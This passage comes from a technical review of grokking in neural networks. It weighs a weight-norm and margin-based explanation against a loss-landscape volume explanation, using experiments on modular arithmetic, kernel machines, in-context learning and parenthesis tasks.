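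Kumar and colleagues see a direct conflict with the efficiency account, because the generalising solutions in their experiments had larger norms than the earlier, memorising ones. But the earlier networks fitted their data imperfectly, so this isn't a comparison at equal output. In the squaring task, the norm of the generalising solution can be calculated. The hidden units have weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on. The output depends only on their average, w̄, and on M, the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ:

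f(x) = a w̄ · x + (aε/2) xᵀMx

The constant a is the output multiplier, and ε now measures how strongly each unit responds to the square of its input. The target is ½(β · x)², so the network matches it exactly when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(aε). The average squared length of a unit's weights is then |β|²/(aε). To reach this solution, the weight norm has to rise if the average squared length starts below this value and fall if it starts above. A rising norm therefore doesn't show that the generalising solution is less efficient. Testing that would require comparing it with a memorising solution that has the same training error.

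Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay speeds up grokking by forcing the features to change. When they raised the decay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer from 1 to 5, the delay in generalization disappeared. Raising the output multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. However, this transformer left the lazy regime early in training and still grokked, so they regard the change from lazy to feature learning as a sufficient but not a necessary cause of grokking.

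### Training at a fixed norm

Liu and colleagues tested the role of the norm by training networks on several tasks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant. The training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at larger ones. On small training sets, the test loss was lowest in a middle range, which they call the Goldilocks zone. They explain grokking by proposing that a network first fits its training data at a norm above this zone, and weight decay then slowly lowers the norm into it.

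Halving the weight decay should then double the delay before generalisation, as in Lyu and colleagues' theorem. A transformer trained on modular addition followed this rule over about two orders of magnitude. But in the image classifier, networks with very weak decay generalised sooner than the rule predicts, perhaps because the training process implicitly regularised them.

When Liu and colleagues held the transformer's norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Efficiency could still play a role here, because it affects the loss at a fixed norm through the margin. For example, a two-layer homogeneous network with two possible answers might have a normalised margin of 1 if it memorises and 2 if it generalises. Its actual margin is the normalised margin times the square of the norm, so at the same norm the margin is twice as large if the network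 generalises.

| Fixed norm | Margin if memorising | Margin if generalising | Loss if memorising | Loss if generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 0.0000001 | 0.00000000000001 |

The generalising circuit has the lower loss at every norm. At a norm of 1, the difference is large enough to clearly affect training. At a norm of 4, the memorising circuit's loss is already so small that plain gradient descent hardly moves the network away from it. With squared error, the advantage disappears once the norm is large enough for both circuits to match the targets exactly.

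A network trained at a high fixed norm can therefore keep memorising even if better solutions exist at that norm. Liu and colleagues treat each run's final training loss as the lowest available at its norm, but a stalled run would look the same. Prieto and colleagues found a stalled run in an image classifier whose starting weights were 100 times their usual size. The softmax had collapsed on nearly all the training examples from the beginning, and without weight decay the network made no further progress. The upper edge of the Goldilocks zone may partly be the norm at which training stops working.

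Networks also don't all generalise at the same norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that networks learning addition modulo 59 grokked at a norm of about 55 or 56, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the table. But this norm fell from about 63 to 49 as weight decay increased from 0.3 to 3, so it seems to depend on the balance between weight decay and the loss. Networks trained with StableMax or WanD generalised while their norm was rising.

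### Penalties other than weight decay

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties. One was the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero. Another was the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours low-rank matrices. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the ℓ₁ penalty, the network generalised even though the Euclidean norm of its weights increased.

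The group proves a general version of the two-phase process described by Boursier and colleagues. If the penalty is weak and the loss satisfies a condition at the start of training, the second phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ), where η is the learning rate and β is the penalty strength. As with weight decay, this phase helps only if solutions with a small penalty generalise.

A problem with two unknowns shows why the choice of penalty matters. Suppose the true answer is (0, 1), and the only training example requires the first number plus twice the second to equal 2. The point (0.4, 0.8) also satisfies this condition and has a smaller Euclidean norm, 0.89 instead of 1. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared norm, therefore favours the wrong answer. An ℓ₁ penalty favours the right answer because its absolute values add up to 1, compared with 1.2 for the wrong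 one. Notsawo and colleagues find the same in larger problems of this kind, where ordinary weight decay can't produce grokking however large the starting weights are.

These results can fit the efficiency account if efficiency is measured by whatever quantity training penalises. The network's architecture also affects which solutions are efficient by that measure. In Lyu and colleagues' two-class classifier, for example, ordinary weight decay acted as an ℓ₁ penalty on the multipliers. Notsawo and colleagues found that deeper linear networks could recover sparse or low-rank solutions without an explicit penalty.

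But this version of the account makes fewer predictions, because we can't use it to predict which circuit training will favour without specifying both the penalty and the architecture. A small Euclidean norm is also no longer a general sign of a good solution. Even a suitable penalty may fail in practice. Prieto and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues consistently found no grokking when they trained transformers with an ℓ₁ penalty. The ℓ₁ penalty's pull on a weight doesn't increase with the weight's size, so it may be too weak to stop large weights from growing.

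### Grokking outside neural networks

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking without a neural network or gradient descent. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Their method, the Recursive Feature Machine, repeats these steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly, using the current measure of similarity.
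2. Calculate how strongly the predictions respond to changes in each direction of the input.
3. Change the measure of similarity to give more weight to the directions with the strongest response.

On modular arithmetic with modulus 61, the training loss was zero at every iteration. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about eight iterations and then rose sharply to 100%. Meanwhile, the matrix that defines similarity gradually developed blocks in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. This pattern suits modular addition, where raising either number by 1 moves the answer one place around the circle. Ordinary kernel machines also learned the task easily when Mallinar and colleagues gave them random features with this pattern.

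Neither weight decay nor a remaining training error can explain this improvement. The norm still matters, because fitting a kernel machine exactly without a penalty normally gives the function with the smallest norm under the current measure of similarity. But the third step changes that measure according to the strength of the responses, not by comparing the norms of memorising and generalising solutions. The experiment shows that slow feature learning is enough to produce a delay followed by a sudden jump, but it doesn't show that neural networks grok for the same reason.

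*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) extends the idea of grokking to models such as Gaussian processes and linear regression. It proposes that a learner groks when it first finds a complex solution with low error and is then guided to a simpler one. The paper treats the weight norm as one measure of complexity and the Goldilocks zone as a region of simple solutions. The theory is broad enough to cover many of the cases above, but it doesn't help to choose between norm and volume, because both can serve as measures of complexity. For example, Scherlis and Belrose's information cost includes both.

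### Can gradient descent replace weight decay?

Lyu and Li proved that gradient descent on cross-entropy loss drifts toward large margins in homogeneous networks. The main reply to the experiments without weight decay is that this drift could favour efficient circuits even while the norm rises.

This drift is very slow under plain gradient descent. Thilak and colleagues cite a result by Soudry and colleagues that, for linear classifiers, the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. At that rate, the gap left after 1,000 steps would halve by about step one million and halve again by about step 10¹². Boursier and colleagues mention earlier evidence that the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay, as one would expect if the drift is slow.

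Adaptive optimisers can speed up the drift because they don't let the steps shrink in proportion to the gradient. Thilak and colleagues cite a proof that RMSProp and a version of Adam without momentum also approach the maximum margin in homogeneous networks. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments with plain gradient descent and a constant learning rate, many updates became too small to change the weights, and the group couldn't produce grokking. With AdamW, or with a learning rate that rose as the gradient shrank, training continued until the softmax collapsed. The drift may therefore be fast enough with Adam, provided the arithmetic stays accurate.

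The StableMax experiment fits this explanation only loosely. Lyu and Li's theorem covers losses that fall exponentially as the logits grow. The StableMax loss falls much more slowly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training with it approaches the largest margin. A circuit with larger logits still has a lower loss, all else being equal, which is a reason to expect training to favor efficient circuits but doesn't prove that it will.

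The reply fails for squared error, which gives each output a target value. Making the logits larger than their targets increases the error, and once the network matches the targets exactly, the gradient is zero. The weights in Kumar and colleagues' networks must therefore have changed because some training error remained, not because larger margins kept lowering the loss, as they do with cross-entropy. Prieto and colleagues found that, with squared error and no regularisation, only shallow networks generalised. Networks with more than one hidden layer didn't, whatever the output multiplier.

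### Where volume explains more

The volume account has an advantage when a network generalises at a high norm without any penalty, as with WanD. It may also explain slingshots better. Thilak and colleagues suggest that with a small ε, Adam can settle only where the loss is fairly flat, and that slingshots push the network out of steeper regions. If flatter regions also tend to have more volume, these jumps would favour large basins regardless of the norm. But they measured curvature only along the direction of each step, so we don't know whether the networks moved to larger basins.

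Volume doesn't explain why Notsawo and colleagues' sparse problems needed an ℓ₁ penalty. Changing the penalty doesn't affect the architecture, the data or the volume of the solutions, but it determines whether the model generalises. Volume also doesn't easily explain the runs with StableMax and ⊥Grad. They used the whole training set at every step, so there was no batch noise to move the weights toward larger regions. The pull toward larger margins explains these runs better.

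Neither account explains the results of Kumar and colleagues or Mallinar and colleagues. Kumar's group used plain gradient descent on squared error, with no penalty, no batch noise and no continuing reward for larger margins, while the kernel machine in Mallinar's work had no network weights whose volume could be measured. Liu and colleagues report another unexplained case, in a network trained to predict a property of molecules with squared error and no weight decay. When the starting weights were three times their usual size, the test loss dropped sharply at around 10,000 steps. The group attributes this to implicit regularisation but doesn't identify its source.

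## Can either account say which generalising mechanism is learned?

Most of the evidence so far concerns the choice between memorising and generalising. Predicting which of several generalising mechanisms a network learns is harder, because they all get the unseen examples right. On modular addition, the norm account can at least explain why the mechanism consists of Fourier waves.

### From the largest margin to Fourier waves

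Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, study a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input. Each unit has a weight u_a for every possible first number, a weight v_b for every second number and a weight w_c for every answer. Given the pair (a, b), it adds

(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

to the logit of answer c. The network trains on the whole addition table modulo a prime p and has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units. Morwani and colleagues prove that in every such network with the largest possible normalised margin, each unit's weights follow cosine waves of a single frequency. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also appears in at least one unit. The proof has three steps:

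1. Replace the worst case with an average. The margin depends on the best wrong answer to the worst pair, so it isn't a sum of contributions from single units. The average gap over all pairs and all wrong answers is such a sum, and it can't be smaller than the margin.
2. Find the units that raise this average most for their norm. A unit's contribution adds up, over all frequencies, the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. Dividing the norm between frequencies wastes it. A unit that splits its squared norm equally between two frequencies contributes 2 × (1/√2)³, or 71%, of what it would contribute with one.
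3. Combine such units so that all wrong answers to every pair get the same score. The margin then equals the average gap, and no network can do better.

The third step requires all the frequencies. With p = 113 and 56 waves of equal strength, every wrong answer scores −0.009 if the right answer scores 1. If any wave is missing, some wrong answers score higher than others.

A network can also get the whole table right without any Fourier structure. Morwani and colleagues describe one that uses two units to store each entry separately. For p = 71, the best Fourier network has about six times the margin of this lookup table at the same norm, under the norm used in the theorem. But the lookup table needs 10,082 units and the networks they trained had only 500, so those networks couldn't have stored the table this way at any norm.

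The trained networks matched the theorem closely. With squared units and a penalty on the norm used in the theorem, the margin approached the predicted maximum and almost every unit used a single frequency. With ReLU units and an ordinary L2 penalty, about 90% of a typical unit's power was in its strongest frequency. In both cases the units were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies.

The same method works for other tables, including those for permutations. Here, representations take the place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For permutations of up to five objects, a network with the largest margin uses every representation except the trivial one. For some other groups, such a network uses only some of them.

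These theorems assume that the training set contains the entire table, so they don't explain how a network generalises from part of it. Training may also fail to reach the solution they describe, as with the earlier result on weak decay.

### How many frequencies, and which ones?

Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of the 56 available frequencies, whereas the theorem requires all of them. If the waves at those five frequencies had equal strength, the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.52. That margin of 0.48 is less than half the margin with all 56 waves.

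The choice of norm may explain the difference. Morwani and colleagues take the Euclidean length of each unit's weights, add up the cubes of these lengths and take the cube root. This norm is the same for a given total signal whether one unit produces it or many do. The ordinary Euclidean norm is smaller when fewer units produce the signal. When the output grows as the cube of the weights, dividing a fixed squared norm equally among m units scales their combined signal by 1/√m.

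A five-frequency network therefore divides its norm among fewer units. Its margin is about 1.6 times that of the 56-frequency network at equal Euclidean norm, if each frequency needs the same number of units. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the output grows only as the square of the weights, so spreading the signal requires no extra norm, which fits the even spread that Morwani and colleagues found. A transformer multiplies more weight matrices together, so under the norm account it should learn fewer frequencies, for the same reason that a larger κ favours a single circuit in Varma and colleagues' toy model. But a transformer's units share the weights that encode the numbers, so the calculation is only a guide.

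Neither account can predict exactly which frequencies a network will use. Multiplying every number in the addition table by the same nonzero number c, modulo p, leaves the table intact, because ca + cb = c(a + b). This changes a Fourier circuit's frequencies and rearranges its weights. With c = 2, a circuit with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 corresponds to one with frequencies 9, 28, 29, 31 and 43. The two circuits have the same norm, margin and volume, so only the random start or the choice of training examples can favour one over the other.

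Sets of frequencies that aren't related in this way can have very different margins. Five equally strong waves with frequencies 1 to 5 would have a margin of only 0.017, because a neighbouring wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. These differences could explain some of the variation in efficiency that Varma and colleagues found between random initialisations.

The theorem also bears on whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza. Morwani and colleagues prove that a network with the largest margin gives every input pair the same margin. A lone Pizza circuit doesn't, so it can't have the largest margin in the squared network. But the theorem doesn't cover the transformers in which Zhong and colleagues found several Pizza circuits working together. Ranking the two methods by norm would require measuring both in the same architecture at the same output.

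### A volume-typical network at the same norm

The closest test for the volume account is *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), from the group that measured the entropy landscape of grokking. It compared two one-layer transformers for addition modulo 67. One was trained with AdamW for 120 epochs. The other was a typical solution, obtained by sampling weight space according to volume. Both had a parameter norm of 30 and got every unseen pair right.

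To compare the weight matrices, they calculated the effective rank, which counts how many independent patterns a matrix makes real use of:

effective rank = exp(−Σ s_i log s_i)

Here s_i is the strength of pattern i (its singular value) as a share of the total. Two equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 2, while two patterns with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The last column of the table shows the value expected for a matrix of the same shape made of independent Gaussian random numbers.

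| Weight matrix | AdamW | Sampled by volume | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, query | 2.2 | 96.8 | 103 |
| Attention, key | 7.2 | 97.4 | 103 |
| Attention, value | 33.6 | 84.2 | 103 |
| Attention, output | 36.2 | 83.5 | 103 |
| First MLP matrix | 48.1 | 116.1 | 124 |
| Second MLP matrix | 33.7 | 116.6 | 124 |

The MLP is the part of the transformer with ordinary hidden units. The matrices that encode the numbers and produce the logits differed much less between the two networks. The encoding matrix had an effective rank of 63.8 in the AdamW network and 68.7 in the sampled one, and the logit matrix had effective ranks of 70.7 and 73.3.

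AdamW therefore didn't reach a volume-typical solution, even though the two networks had the same norm and accuracy. One sampled network can't show how much the rank varies among typical solutions. But if AdamW reached solutions with probability proportional to their volume, an effective rank as low as 2.2 in the query matrix would have been extremely unlikely, because nearly all matrices of that size have a much higher one.

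The comparison with random numbers suggests a simpler explanation for the higher ranks than the richer feature representations Zhang and colleagues infer. Sampling by volume leaves any weight that hardly affects the loss close to random, and random entries give a matrix a high effective rank whether or not the network uses them. The sampled network's query and key matrices have effective ranks close to that of pure noise, so it may run the same algorithm as the AdamW network, with more noise in its weights.

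A second experiment tested how well the two networks kept their skill while learning new examples. Zhang and colleagues added 500 examples written in new symbols to the original training set and trained each network until it fitted more than 99.8% of the combined set. The table shows each network's accuracy on the original unseen pairs after this training.

| Added examples | AdamW | Sampled by volume |
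|---|---|---|
| Random answers | about 75% | about 95% |
| x² + y modulo 37 | about 84% | above 98% |
| x + y modulo 37 | about 97% | about 100% |

Accuracy on the original training pairs stayed at 100% throughout. Zhang and colleagues call the AdamW network's hidden fragility the "grokked illusion". They suggest that the sampled network keeps its skill because it lies in a much larger region of good solutions, so its weights can change a lot without leaving that region. Its query matrix did change far more than the AdamW network's (the cosine similarity between old and new weights was 0.84, against 0.996), but the second MLP matrix and the output matrix changed more in the AdamW network.

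The experiment used only one network of each type. The ten repetitions varied the random seed of the later training, so they don't show how much other AdamW or volume-typical networks would forget. The starting losses also differed, at about 0.37 for the sampled network and 0.14 for the AdamW one, which correspond to average probabilities of roughly 0.69 and 0.87 for the right answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the link between effective rank and forgetting as a correlation.

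They also didn't work out which circuit either network used. Deleting the Fourier frequencies from each network's logits, as Nanda and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether the two networks depend on the same kind of waves. The results are evidence against training by volume, but without this test they don't show that the volume account predicts a different mechanism.

### The same waves in different encodings

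In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) found that networks can learn the same features but need different numbers of weights to encode them. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 70% of the addition table modulo 113. By changing only the scale of the starting weights, they could make it either grok or learn steadily, with little delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

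The grokked networks and the steadily trained ones both learned Fourier waves, with most units tuned to one frequency. On a measure that is about 0.5 when a unit uses only the sine and cosine of one frequency, the grokked networks averaged 0.43 and the steadily trained ones 0.53.

Manning-Coe and colleagues measured how compactly the networks encoded these waves by deleting a growing share of the smallest weights in each layer and tracking accuracy on unseen pairs. Steadily trained networks with smaller starting weights tolerated more deletion but also had a higher training loss. The starting scale made little difference in the grokked networks. With ten times the usual weight decay and small starting weights, the researchers could delete 95% of the weights and lose only 5% in accuracy. The Fourier structure was breaking down in these extreme cases, and 30% more weight decay stopped the networks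 from learning at all.

A network's compressibility isn't the same as its efficiency in Varma and colleagues' sense. Two networks with equal norms can differ in how many weights could be removed, because the norm can come from a few large weights or many small ones. The group also found no relationship between compressibility and the LLC, so compressibility doesn't seem to be a substitute for volume either.

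The experiment does show that the starting scale can influence the encoding even when the data, architecture and weight decay are the same. If training always reached the solution with the lowest total loss, the starting scale would affect only how long training took.

The trade-off between loss and compressibility also depended on batch size, and disappeared when Manning-Coe and colleagues increased the batch from 64 to 200 examples. Under the volume account, the noise from smaller batches could explain this difference, but smaller batches also give more updates per pass through the data, about 140 instead of 45. The trade-off was also absent in the group's other task, in which a network classified the physical state of simulated magnets.

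### Copying from context or memorising labels

Transformers can solve some tasks either by in-context learning, which uses examples in the current input, or by in-weights learning, which uses associations stored during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) designed a task that allows either. Each input shows eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight come from the same class as the ninth, so the network can copy their label. It can also memorise the label of each class, because these labels stay the same throughout training.

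To find out which mechanism a network used, Singh and colleagues gave the characters new random labels in each test input, so that only a network that used the context could do better than guessing. In-context learning appeared early in training but gradually gave way to in-weights learning, while the training loss kept falling. This happened in networks of different depths and on different datasets.

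Singh and colleagues found that L2 regularisation made in-context learning last longer. At suitable strengths, in-context learning did not decline in training runs of up to 50 million steps. They infer that the in-context circuit has a lower norm than the in-weights circuit. With penalties above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, and no in-weights learning replaced it.

The norm account can explain this pattern if memorising labels lowers the loss slightly but requires larger weights. Singh and colleagues suggest that the loss might be lower because a little attention always goes to irrelevant items, which makes matching an image to the context imprecise. For example, if memorising reduces the loss by 0.001 but adds 100 to the squared norm, a penalty of α/2 times the squared norm favours in-context learning once α exceeds 0.00002.

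The strength of weight decay cancels out when comparing circuits on modular addition, but here it would help determine which mechanism is learned, because one could reach a lower loss than the other.

The effect of weight decay also depends on which weights it covers. When Singh and colleagues applied it only to the attention layers, in-context learning still faded. It lasted longer when they applied decay to the MLP layers or to the network that encodes the images, which probably store many of the memorised labels. Decay may therefore work by penalising the use of those layers, so the result doesn't establish that the in-context circuit has the lower norm overall.

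*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyses a minimal model in which an L2 penalty applied only to the attention parameter causes in-context learning to fade, provided the network has memorised enough of the data. Without the penalty, that parameter keeps growing and in-context learning persists. The same kind of penalty can preserve or destroy a mechanism, depending on where it acts. However, in-context learning faded without any penalty in the transformers that Singh and colleagues trained, and the minimal model doesn't reproduce this.

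### A trade-off between loss and LLC

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the volume account to explain a similar transition. In its task, each sequence has a hidden rule, which is a list of eight numbers. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and its answer y is the dot product of x and the hidden rule, plus some noise. The transformer sees up to 15 pairs of x and y and has to predict y for a new x.

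During training, the hidden rules come from a fixed list of M rules. The network can memorise this list and average its rules, weighted by how well each fits the pairs seen so far. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates any rule from the pairs, so it also works on rules outside the list. With a finite list, memorising gives the lowest possible loss, but its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as M grows.

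With 128 rules or fewer, the transformers ended close to the memorising method, and with 362 or more they ended close to ridge regression. In between, they ended with a mixture of the two. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. With 128 rules, for example, the loss on new rules was lowest after about 14,700 of the 150,000 training steps.

Carroll and colleagues compare the free energies of the two solutions. If ridge regression has the higher loss but the lower LLC, the Bayesian posterior favours it as long as

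(log n)/n > (difference in loss) / (difference in LLC)

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose the LLCs differ by 20. With a loss difference of 0.01, the preference changes at about 20,000 examples, and with a difference of 0.001 it changes at about 250,000. A longer list of rules makes the difference in loss smaller, so ridge regression should last longer.

They tested this by estimating the LLC of the fully trained networks. The LLC of networks that had memorised rose with M and overtook the ridge solution's at about the list length where transient ridge regression first appeared, as the explanation requires. Above M = 32 it levelled off, which they hadn't expected. Because the estimates come from the end of training, they may not describe the solutions that influenced training earlier.

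The results for the longest lists are also hard to reconcile with the formula, which implies that even a small advantage in loss eventually outweighs any difference in LLC. Above the threshold, the networks never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider limited capacity, too little training and differences between training and Bayesian inference, but don't settle on an explanation. They also note that their trade-off doesn't cover grokking, where the network moves to a simpler solution with about the same loss. A low LLC would favour that solution from the start, so explaining why the network memorises first would require the formula's smaller terms.

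### Can these experiments separate norm from volume?

Carroll and colleagues used no weight decay, so a penalty on the norm can't explain why their networks approached ridge regression. The drift toward large margins can't explain it either, because they used a squared-error loss. That favours the volume account, but the norm could still play a part. If the memorising solution needs larger weights, a network that starts with small weights may take longer to build it. Tracking the norm through the transition would help test this.

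The character-labelling experiments have the opposite gap, because Singh and colleagues varied the penalty on the norm but didn't measure the LLC. The volume account alone gives no reason for L2 regularisation to preserve in-context learning, but a free energy that includes the norm does give one. Memorising thousands of labels probably requires both a larger norm and more precisely set weights, which raise the LLC. The two experiments therefore can't show whether the difference in norm or the difference in LLC decides the outcome.

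The two accounts make different predictions for very long training. Under the norm account, the more general mechanism can last forever if weight decay is strong enough, because its total loss stays lower. If the LLC alone delays the mechanism with the lower loss, that mechanism should always take over eventually. So far, experiments have shown persistence both with and without a penalty, but only within the training times each group tried. A better test would use a single task, vary weight decay and batch size separately, and measure the norm and LLC of both solutions.

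Such a test would also have to rule out an explanation that uses neither norm nor volume. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that transient in-context learning is a form of underfitting. The memorising solution can be written as a sum of terms of increasing degree, and the low-degree terms alone approximate the generalising solution closely. On this view, training moves the network towards the memorising solution from the start, and the network generalises only because it has so far learned a rough approximation of that solution. The paper also reports that transformers implement this kind of truncated solution.

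A task with parentheses would allow a cleaner comparison, because two different rules fit the training data perfectly. The network has to accept correctly nested sequences such as (()()) and reject all others. The training set leaves out sequences such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but aren't properly nested. A network can therefore either count the parentheses or check the nesting, and its answers on the missing sequences show which rule it uses. *Patterning* uses this task as an example of data that several algorithms fit.

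*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained many transformers on this task and found that weight decay, depth and the random seed all influenced which rule they learned. Under the norm account, weight decay should have an effect if the two rules reach different losses or respond differently to the penalty. Measuring the norm and the LLC of networks that learned each rule would show whether weight decay favours the rule with the smaller norm, and whether noisier training favours the one with the lower LLC. Because the seed also matters, even both measurements together may predict only how often networks learn each rule, not which rule a particular network will learn.
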